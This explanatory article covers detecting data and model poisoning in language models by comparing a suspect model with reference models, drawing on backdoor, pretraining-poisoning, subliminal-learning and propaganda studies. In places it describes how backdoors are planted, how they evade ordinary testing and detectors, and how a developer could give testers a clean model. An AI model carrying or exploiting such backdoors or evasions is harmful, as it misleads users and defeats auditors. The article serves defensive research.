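# Comparing models and evaluators to detect signs of poisoning

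## Poisoning, backdoors and what a comparison between models can show

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until that output fits a large body of examples. Someone poisons a model by deliberately altering the training data, or the training itself, to change how the model behaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. It dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, to 2006.

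A cross-model check looks for poisoning in a finished model by running the same inputs through several models and flagging behaviour that only one of them shows. The model being examined is the suspect model, and the models it is compared with are reference models. An attacker who tampered with one model has usually not tampered with the others, so the planted behaviour should stand out.

### Backdoors and untriggered biases

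*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) distinguishes poisoning attacks that tamper only with the training data from those that also require someone to present the model with a trigger once it is in use. A trigger is a word, pattern or kind of content that switches on the planted behaviour. A planted behaviour that appears only with its trigger is called a backdoor.

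In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example of a backdoor. They trained a network to recognise US traffic signs, using some images of stop signs that had a small yellow square on them and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The network classified most plain stop signs correctly, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same error on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it.

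A planted bias that needs no trigger, such as a secret word, can affect users without further action by the attacker. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models on text that included planted conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival, for instance HP printers to Epson printers. Any user who asks a poisoned model to compare the two may get the slanted answer.

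The two kinds overlap. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models to test defences. Some respond to a planted token such as "pls", but one family turns negative whenever the conversation concerns Elon Musk. That is formally a backdoor with a person as its trigger, but many ordinary users would set it off by accident. How often a trigger appears in normal use matters more to a checker than whether the poisoning is called a backdoor.

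### Why ordinary testing misses them

Testers usually judge a model by its score on ordinary inputs held back from training. A backdoor barely changes that score, because ordinary inputs lack the trigger. The poisoned sign network averaged 89.3% on clean images, and an honestly trained network of the same design averaged 90.0%. A buyer who required 85% would have accepted both, and Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone is not enough. Attackers have good reason to choose triggers that rarely appear in ordinary inputs. NIST notes that a trigger common in normal use would make the model less useful and its users suspicious.

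Language models show the same pattern. One of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted makes a model reply in gibberish when a certain string appears in the prompt. Up to 100% of replies were gibberish when the string was present, but poisoned models produced gibberish as rarely as unpoisoned ones when it was absent. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean models that had the same fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) without the poisoned examples. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four general benchmarks was within roughly 2.5% of the clean models'.

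These backdoors did have some effect on ordinary test scores. On one of those four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, accuracy changed by up to 10%. It fell in models with a backdoor that stops them refusing harmful requests and rose in models with a backdoor for negative sentiment. In the traffic-sign experiment, accuracy on speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 82.9%, though average accuracy remained respectable. A tester with only the suspect model would see nothing unusual in any of these scores, and would need an unpoisoned model of the same kind to detect the change.

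An untriggered bias shows on ordinary inputs, but it can still escape detection because there is often no correct answer to compare the output with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained small language models on web text containing planted praise for one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted name than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model favoured the promoted name 71.5% of the time.

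Whether a score of 71.5% is suspicious depends on what a clean model would score, which is not exactly 50% because unpoisoned web text has leanings of its own. The clean models scored between 52.1% and 55.3%, depending on size. The clean twin of the largest model scored 52.5%, 19 points below the poisoned model. After instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the gap shrank to under 3 points. With 20 test pairs for each pair of rivals, a gap that small is hard to distinguish from chance.

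Comparing a suspect model with reference models gives the checker a standard for judging the suspect's behavior when a test has none, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. If no prompt happens to contain the trigger, a backdoored suspect will agree with its references on every prompt, so the checker can't tell from the agreement whether the suspect has a backdoor.

### What a lone departure shows

Suppose five language models from five developers answer the question "Which printers are more reliable, HP or Epson?" Four say it depends on the product line and the kind of use, and the fifth recommends HP. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the checker asks several more times and rewords the question, and the pattern stays the same.

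Anything that affects all five models equally cannot explain why the fifth answers differently. This rules out the wording of the question and the facts and opinions that all five learned from the same well-known websites. The difference is therefore evidence of a cause specific to the fifth model, which the checker can look for in its data, its fine-tuning, its weights or the instructions its developer gave it.

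It does not show that the cause is poison, because the fifth developer may have trained its model to give decisive answers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran into this problem when they compared backdoored models with the originals they had built them from. One of their methods seemed to detect the backdoor, because it ranked the trigger at or near the top of the list of words that the fine-tuned model had learned to respond to. But the trigger ranked just as high in control models that they trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. A high rank therefore showed that the model had learned to read the word, but not that the word had any effect on what the model did.

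The departure also doesn't show that the majority is right. Zhang and colleagues also planted false facts, including that California is larger than Texas. If that claim had reached four of the five models through a shared collection of web text, the one model that disagreed would be correct. Shared poisoning like this can make the check flag the clean model instead of the poisoned ones. If the claim had reached all five, no model would stand out. A fifth model could also differ from the rest and be correct because its training data is more recent.

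A standing objection to relying on reference models is that defenders rarely have one they know is clean. Hughes and colleagues count this access among the unrealistic advantages that earlier research gave defenders. A cross-model check requires somewhat less, because the reference need not be clean as long as it does not carry the same poison as the suspect. A reference with an unrelated backdoor is still usable, since that backdoor stays inactive on most inputs and will produce different odd behavior from the suspect's when it does fire. However, it is usually hard to establish that the references are free of the suspect's poison.

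### Four situations, and what the checker can see

How much a comparison can reveal depends on which parts of the models can be inspected. The most limited access covers only their outputs. The next level adds token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities can reveal a leaning that has not yet changed the visible answer. Deeper access includes the weights and the training data.

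| Situation | Outputs | Token probabilities | Weights | Training data | Likely references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying outsourced training | Yes | Yes | Yes | The client's own data, but not what the trainer may have added | Models the client trains on the same data |
| Adopting an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | The model it was fine-tuned from, or its relatives |
| Auditing through a programming interface | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | Other developers' models |
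| Training on untrusted data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too much to read | Models trained on other parts of the data |

In outsourced training, a client sends data and instructions to a company with the necessary computers and gets a trained model back. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer-protection authority that orders a model this way to test the company's honesty. The authority knows the data and the training recipe, but repeating the training and finding different weights would not prove tampering, because parallel computation is not exactly repeatable and even two runs without tampering give different weights. The authority therefore trains fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some deliberately poisoned, and checks which group the delivered model resembles. This is affordable for the image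 classifiers in their experiments, but most clients could not afford it for a large language model.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the checker seldom knows what the model was trained on. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the checker has the weights of the suspect model and of the model it came from, but no training data and no hint of the trigger or the behaviour. The checker can then compare the weights directly, without first finding a prompt that sets off the backdoor. Having the weights also allows methods that need no reference model. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from a single model, but it needs the model's files and cannot examine a model available only through a programming interface.

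An auditor working through a programming interface (API) sends prompts to a model on the developer's computers and reads the responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced systems is often limited to this, at the developer's discretion. Only some interfaces return token probabilities, and the usual access labels don't reliably show which ones do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts token probabilities as "grey-box" access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and can read its logs and standing instructions. An auditor would do better to ask for a list of what the access includes. The standing instructions matter because an outsider who sees only answers cannot tell whether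 an oddity comes from the model or from its operator's instructions.

A developer who trains a model on web text has access to all of it, but nobody can read that much. Graf and colleagues studied planted comments on public web pages and estimated that they could end up in about 0.13% of the documents in a typical training collection after the usual filtering. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the collection they used for comparison, which was 0.067%. The developer can also choose which data each model is trained on, and so make its own reference models, an option the others mostly lack.

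### Three rates

Studies of poisoning report their results as three rates. Suppose a researcher backdoors a model, puts the trigger into 50 prompts and gets the planted behaviour in 45 of the answers. The attack success rate is 90%. The researcher then runs a check on 20 models with similar backdoors and on 100 clean models. The check flags 16 of the backdoored models, a detection rate of 80%, and 5 of the clean ones, a false positive rate of 5%.

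The attack success rate measures how well the poison works, but it means little without the rate at which the same behaviour appears when the trigger is absent. In one of the models that Hughes and colleagues built, the trigger raised compliance with harmful requests from 23% to 82%. In another, it raised a planted hostility to one person from 0% to 100%, so that behaviour depended far more clearly on the trigger.

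The detection rate and the false positive rate describe the check, and they should be reported together because a check that flags every model will detect every poisoned one. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both. At a false positive rate of 5%, its method, which needs no reference model, reached a mean detection rate of 99.3%, compared with 54.8% for the strongest earlier defence. Retraining the models using the triggers the method found cut the attack success rate from 95% to 1%.

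The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured over models or outputs. A 5% rate over models means that investigators examine one in twenty clean models unnecessarily. Over outputs, it means that one in twenty ordinary answers is flagged, so a busy service would produce false alarms almost constantly.

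## What the comparison assumes about the models

A cross-model check depends on four assumptions:

- At least one of the compared models lacks the poison.
- Clean models behave alike on the inputs the checker uses.
- Those inputs bring out the planted behaviour.
- The attacker cannot tamper with the comparison.

One clean model is enough to produce a disagreement, but a checker who always treats the outlier as the poisoned model makes the stronger assumption that most of the models are clean.

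*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that needs only one reference model. It replaces any token to which the suspect model gives at least 20 times the probability that the reference does, using the reference's choice instead. In one backdoored chat model, this cut the attack success rate from 77% to 3%. The method assumes only that the same attacker has not compromised both models. That isn't quite enough, because two attackers who independently copied the same published attack could defeat it.

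A backdoor may leave a faint trace on ordinary text, such as a slightly raised probability for the words it makes the model produce, which a checker might detect without knowing the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues found such traces in their backdoored models. But when they trained variants to stay close to the original model whenever the trigger was absent, comparing output probabilities or internal activity on ordinary text mostly failed to reveal the backdoor. Comparing the weights still worked in nearly every case, but other modifications defeated that comparison, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

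A company can tamper with the comparison simply by giving the tester a clean model and everyone else a poisoned one. In Berta and colleagues' scenario, the consumer-protection authority acts as a mystery shopper, so the company has no reason to treat its order differently. Auditors who work through a programming interface have less protection, because the operator decides which model answers each request.

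### Separateness against likeness

Reference models are least likely to share the suspect's poison when different people made them, using different data and different machines. But these differences also tend to make clean models answer differently from the suspect, so planted behaviour is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

Suppose a planted behaviour appears on 5 of 1,000 test prompts. If clean models usually disagree with each other on about 2 prompts, a suspect model that disagrees with them on 7 stands out. If clean models usually disagree on about 150, the count varies by 10 or so in either direction by chance, so a suspect model that disagrees on 155 looks ordinary.

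References from other makers are separate from the suspect model but noisy, because they differ from it in many ways unrelated to poisoning. For example, Li and colleagues' method ignores any difference smaller than twentyfold and replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on prompts without a trigger, but that could still mean a dozen false alarms in a 300-token answer.

Training the references by the suspect's own recipe, on machines that the checker trusts, reduces differences unrelated to poisoning. Berta and colleagues do this, varying only the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Some of these differences still remain, so the checker has to decide how much difference to allow. Berta and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the starting weights gave image classifiers very different boundaries between classes.

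Retraining can expose a company that secretly added to the data or altered the training, but not poison that was in the original data, because the retrained reference models would learn it too. Hughes and colleagues could leave the poisoned examples out of their clean models' training data only because they had planted the poison themselves.

The better design therefore depends on where the checker thinks poison could have entered. A client that trusts its own data but not the company training on it should retrain the model on that data. If a developer trusts its machines but not its web text, it would learn little from retraining on the same text and needs reference models trained on different data.

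### What a common source does to the odds

Models from different makers can still have something in common, such as a collection of web text, and a small chance of poison in that common source can outweigh a great deal of separateness. Suppose an attacker poisons each of *m* models separately with probability *p*. Suppose also that the models share one source, and that with probability *q* someone has poisoned it and thereby all of them. Every model then carries the poison in either of two cases: the common source is bad, or the source is sound (probability 1 − *q*) and all *m* separate attacks succeed (probability *p*^*m*). Adding the two gives

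P(all poisoned) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*^*m*

The table uses *p* = 5% and *q* = 1%, which are illustrative values.

| Models compared (*m*) | All poisoned, if only separate attacks existed | All poisoned, with the common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

With five models, separate attacks alone would poison all of them about 3 times in 10 million. The common source raises that to about 1 in 100. Adding a second model helps a lot, a third helps a little, and any more add almost nothing, because the chance that all of them are poisoned can never fall below *q*. Money for a fourth or fifth model would be better spent on finding references with less in common. If *q* were 0.1% instead of 1%, three models would all be poisoned only 0.11% of the time.

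Even the figure of 1 in 100 understates how often the check misses poison, because it counts all suspects and most are clean. An auditor wants to know how often a poisoned suspect escapes detection. In this example, 5.95% of suspects are poisoned, and in 1% of cases the suspect and its four references all are. Dividing 1% by 5.95% gives about 17%, so roughly one poisoned suspect in six would agree with every reference. If all the attacks were separate, it would be one in 160,000.

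The formula leaves out two complications. Separate attackers would seldom plant the same behaviour, so *p*^*m* overstates the danger from separate attacks, and the common source matters even more than the table indicates. A source may also affect only some of the models, leaving clean ones that may be outvoted.

### Programs written separately that failed together

An aircraft once crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a system that its designers had built in triplicate for safety. Knight and Leveson mention the crash in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) to introduce their question of whether software has the same weakness.

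Engineers had proposed a technique called N-version programming, in which several people write the same critical program independently and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they all fail together shrinks very quickly as more are added. The technique was already in use on the Airbus A310, where two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount.

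Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program so that the screening would not remove faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

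Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at the two universities made the same mistakes. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

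The result annoyed the technique's supporters, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They said that the students in the experiment had worked casually, that the testing was inadequate and that the task was too small. They also cited their own study, in which six programs had 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that a group led by NASA, the US space agency, had tested 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group, and he and Knight both co-wrote its paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy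 for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on the narrow question of statistical independence, because they had tested it and could find no such test in the UCLA study. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at all when lives depend on extremely low failure rates.

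The dispute also showed a conflict between keeping programs independent and making them similar enough to compare. The UCLA programs had to agree on intermediate values as well as final ones so that a voter could compare both. Their specification therefore ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and data structures, while Knight and Leveson's six-page specification described only what the program should do. Knight and Leveson concluded that the UCLA designs were "for all practical purposes, identical", which left little diversity to provide protection. But they also had to impose some similarity. In an earlier experiment with the same problem, correct programs had appeared to fail because they did equivalent calculations in different orders and rounding made their results differ slightly. To prevent this, Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers.

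They never said that voting was useless, and a recent repeat of the experiment shows how it can help. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write the launch program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the screening. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Using different agents often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs in which different agents wrote the two programs and both failed at least once, 87 had programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

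Even so, grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times on its own. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but at least two members shared many of the remaining failures, and voting cannot remove those.

A cross-model check is good at catching behaviour peculiar to one model and poor at catching behaviour that several share. Even without poisoning, language models share some errors, so agreement among three reference models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be.

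### Exposing a tampered compiler with a second one

Knight and Leveson studied accidental errors, whereas poisoning is deliberate. A closer precedent is an attack on compilers, the programs that translate human-readable source code into an executable that the computer runs. Someone who tampers with a compiler can make it insert malicious code into other programs and into every new copy of itself. The malicious code doesn't appear in the compiler's source code, and recompiling that source with the tampered compiler reproduces the tampering. Computer scientists call this the "trusting trust" attack, after a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson. It resembles a backdoor in a model because the malicious behaviour appears only when the compiler compiles certain programs.

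Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect it with a second compiler. The checker needs the suspect compiler, its published source code, and the source code of its "parent", the compiler that supposedly produced it. The parent is often just an earlier version. The check then has three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
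2. Use the program that results to compile the suspect's published source code.
3. Compare the output of that step with the suspect, bit for bit.

The two parents, the program from step 1 and the original parent, should produce identical output when they compile the suspect's source code. They may look quite different inside, but both come from the same source code and so should do the same thing. If their outputs differ, either the suspect doesn't correspond to its source code or one of the method's other assumptions is false. The two compilers don't need to produce identical executables from the same source code, and normally they don't. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* calls the belief that they must a misconception that is hard to shake.

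Wheeler recommends first rebuilding the suspect compiler by its original process. Many organisations do not record enough detail to reproduce their own software, and a mismatch caused by missing details would look like tampering. A tampered compiler can pass this preliminary test, so the test serves only as a control.

The method requires a second compiler that Wheeler calls "trusted", meaning only that there is justified confidence it contains no triggers or malicious code that would affect the result of the check. The compiler can be slow, have irrelevant defects, or even be malicious in other ways. The same standard applies to a reference model, which can have flaws as long as they don't affect the comparison. The second compiler must also translate the parent's programming language correctly, and the parent must always give the same output for the same input.

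Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small sabotaged one. The sabotaged compiler correctly compiled a factorial program but altered a login program. The method produced an executable that matched the clean version of that compiler and differed from the sabotaged one.

Wheeler concluded that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine this method. Two teams may well make the same mistake by accident, but they are extremely unlikely to both write the same self-copying sabotage by accident. The same is true of models, since correlated mistakes among clean models are not in themselves a reason to expect shared poisoning, which usually requires a common source or a common attacker. Wheeler's other argument does not apply to models. It relies on a compiler check having only one relevant input,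 the source code of the parent and the suspect, which the checker already has. A language model accepts endless possible prompts, and the checker may never try one that contains the trigger.

An attacker could defeat the compiler check by tampering with the second compiler in the same way. This is difficult because the defender can choose that compiler after the attack, use several, or write one and keep it secret. People who check models can similarly avoid announcing their references in advance. The attacker could also attack the comparison itself, for example by making the computer show a clean copy of the compiler to anyone who inspects the file while running a different one. Wheeler's remedy is to shut the machine down and read the file directly from storage.

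Compilers can be compared more strictly than models. The second compiler provides an independent check, and the shared source code makes the results comparable. Because compiling is repeatable, a checker can require an exact match. Training usually isn't repeatable, so a checker who retrains a model has to accept a close match.

Even a perfect match between a model and its retrained copy would show only that the model corresponds to its training data, which may itself contain something harmful. Wheeler stresses that the compiler check has the same limit. Passing it shows only that a compiler corresponds to its source code, and a person still has to read that code to find anything harmful in it.

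## How the same poison can reach several models

Developers working separately may still use the same web text, base model, fine-tuning data or outputs from an older model. A model's lineage is the set of base weights, data, suppliers and teacher models behind it. A checker can compare lineages to work out which reference models might share the suspect's poison.

### Common web data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict text taken largely from the public web. Earlier experiments on poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need more poisoned pages to corrupt them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed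 number of poisoned documents would be enough regardless of model size.

Researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), generally giving larger models proportionally more text. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

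The same pattern appeared when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and hardly on their share of the data.

These results are limited because a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards and both backdoors are simple. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive instruction tuning. When they kept training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

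If the number of poisoned pages needed is constant, shared web data is a serious problem for cross-model checks. Under the old assumption, pages that poisoned a small model would leave a much larger one clean, so the larger one could serve as a reference. With a constant number, the same few hundred pages could poison every model whose developer collected them. In the formula for a common source, a bigger training set would not lower *q*.

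However, developers filter their data differently. Suppose an attacker publishes 400 pages, and one developer's filters keep 300 while another's keep 80. Based on the experiments, the first model would probably acquire the backdoor and the second would not. The constant number of poisoned documents needed may also not apply to biases that have no trigger. A model learns about a rare trigger only from the poisoned documents, whereas planted praise for a car maker competes with everything else in the training data about cars.

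According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of pretraining data. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, an attacker would need only a tiny fraction of those edits.

A checker can look for suspicious pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that anyone can query and many developers use for training. It releases roughly 2 billion items a month. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research unit of the Atlantic Council, used the archive to track the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

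A page archived by Common Crawl has not necessarily reached any model. DFRLab tested this by giving the opening sentence of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without assistant training. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and the archive held at least 17 copies of that article. It could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have read them without memorising them. For several sites in a Chinese network, the archive had saved only empty pages because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load the text, so a checker should open the archived copies as well as count them.

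*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that common web text can shift a model's opinions. It reports that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When the researchers further trained an older open model on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

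Waight and colleagues also asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Comparing the models with each other only in Chinese could miss a leaning that they all share, but comparing each model's Chinese answers with its English ones reveals it. The gap alone doesn't prove that state media caused it, since Chinese and English web text differ in many other ways.

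To find out whether two models share web data, a checker can look up their training cut-off dates and search the archive for the suspected sites. It is more useful to know which crawls the developers used and how many documents from those sites remained after filtering, but only the developers can provide that information.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected case of one source influencing many chatbots. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They also said that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

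Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. In their own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions, of which only 5% supported disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

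The newest and largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), also found low rates. It collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were drawn from the propaganda, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news sources far more often. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported in August on a smaller test by NPR and NewsGuard. In that test, chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods and did better than search engines.

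Results vary this much largely because auditors choose different questions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views, but in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones. The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned. It covered only data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When asked about contested or false claims on these topics, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

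Two models from different companies could reach nearly the same figure without sharing any poisoned training data, because both searched the web while answering. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, both relied on statements from Russia's defence ministry. Claude's answer included the caveat that it could find no independent confirmation, while one of Mistral's answers was an unqualified yes. When the researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, its answers ranged from denying there was any evidence to stating the claim as fact.

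Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain most of what they saw. If the network had influenced the models' training, they reason, references to its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, nearly all of the 34 answers that cited the sites were to very narrow questions that mainstream media had not covered.

This is good evidence about live search but weaker evidence about training, because a model can absorb a claim from its training data without citing the page it came from. The timing supports their conclusion better. They ran their test in April 2025, and Common Crawl had archived only 37 pages of the English-language site by the previous November, so the models could have learned little from that part of the archive. Later models could have learned much more. A propagandist can also deliberately create a gap in coverage by inventing an event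 that no reliable outlet has reason to cover.

When comparing models, a checker can ask each question with web search on and then off. If a claim disappears without search, the model was probably taking it from pages it had just read. If the claim persists, the checker has reason to suspect the training data. Blocking suspicious sites is less informative, because other sites may carry the same claims. When GDI's researchers excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites almost vanished from the results, but the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed. With only 34 answers in each condition, the test was too small to be conclusive.

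### A common base model

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, so many products start from the same open-weight base model. A backdoor in the base model may pass to all of them, but it is uncertain how often it would survive their fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on this inconclusive, because some studies used fairly small models and another planted its backdoors only after pretraining.

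A checker who compares a suspect model with its base model can find only poison added after the base was finished. Comparing two companies' models built on the same base has the same weakness. And if one company's fine-tuning erases a backdoor in the base and the other's does not, the second company will appear to have introduced it.

An open-weight model's download page usually lists its base model. If it doesn't, the checker can compare the models' weights directly. Two models fine-tuned from the same base normally have much more similar weights than two that started from different random values. A matching tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is weaker evidence because unrelated models sometimes use the same one. For a product available only through an API, the checker has to ask the company for the exact name and version of the base.

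### A common fine-tuning set or supplier

Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors or use public collections such as Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. An attacker who infiltrates one contractor could affect all its clients, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than that of poisoning web pages.

Mixing a contractor's data with a lot of clean data may not protect a model if the contractor's data is poisoned. Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API.

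The checker should ask for the name, version and cryptographic hash of every fine-tuning dataset. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so two developers can compare hashes to find out whether they used identical files without sharing the files. Different hashes don't prove that the data is unrelated, because the developers may have edited the same collection differently. The checker should also ask who the subcontractors are, since two suppliers may employ the same people, and whether people or a model wrote the answers.

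### A common teacher

Developers often train a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that students could pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the standard experiment, in which a teacher that favours a particular animal writes only continuations of number sequences. A student trained on those numbers may then name that animal as its favourite.

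This transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the base models differed, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation was that models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher on any text also becomes more like it in other respects.

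Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can spread from teacher models to students. Their teachers answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They trained students from the same base model on number sequences, using the teachers' token probabilities. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on prompts with male names or no name. A checker who tried one prompt with a female name on such a student would miss the backdoor about three times in four. The students' rate varied between training runs, from 15.0% to 38.8%.

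Later experiments have mostly confirmed that transfer between families is weak, though not always absent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction for three animals. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

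In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many more combinations, mostly with very small models. When teacher and student came from the same model in the Pythia family, 97% of the students had a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal was typically 35 percentage points above the control's. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% of students exceeded every control, typically by 2.5 points. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than in the other, so a failed test from model A to model B is weak evidence about transfer from B to A.

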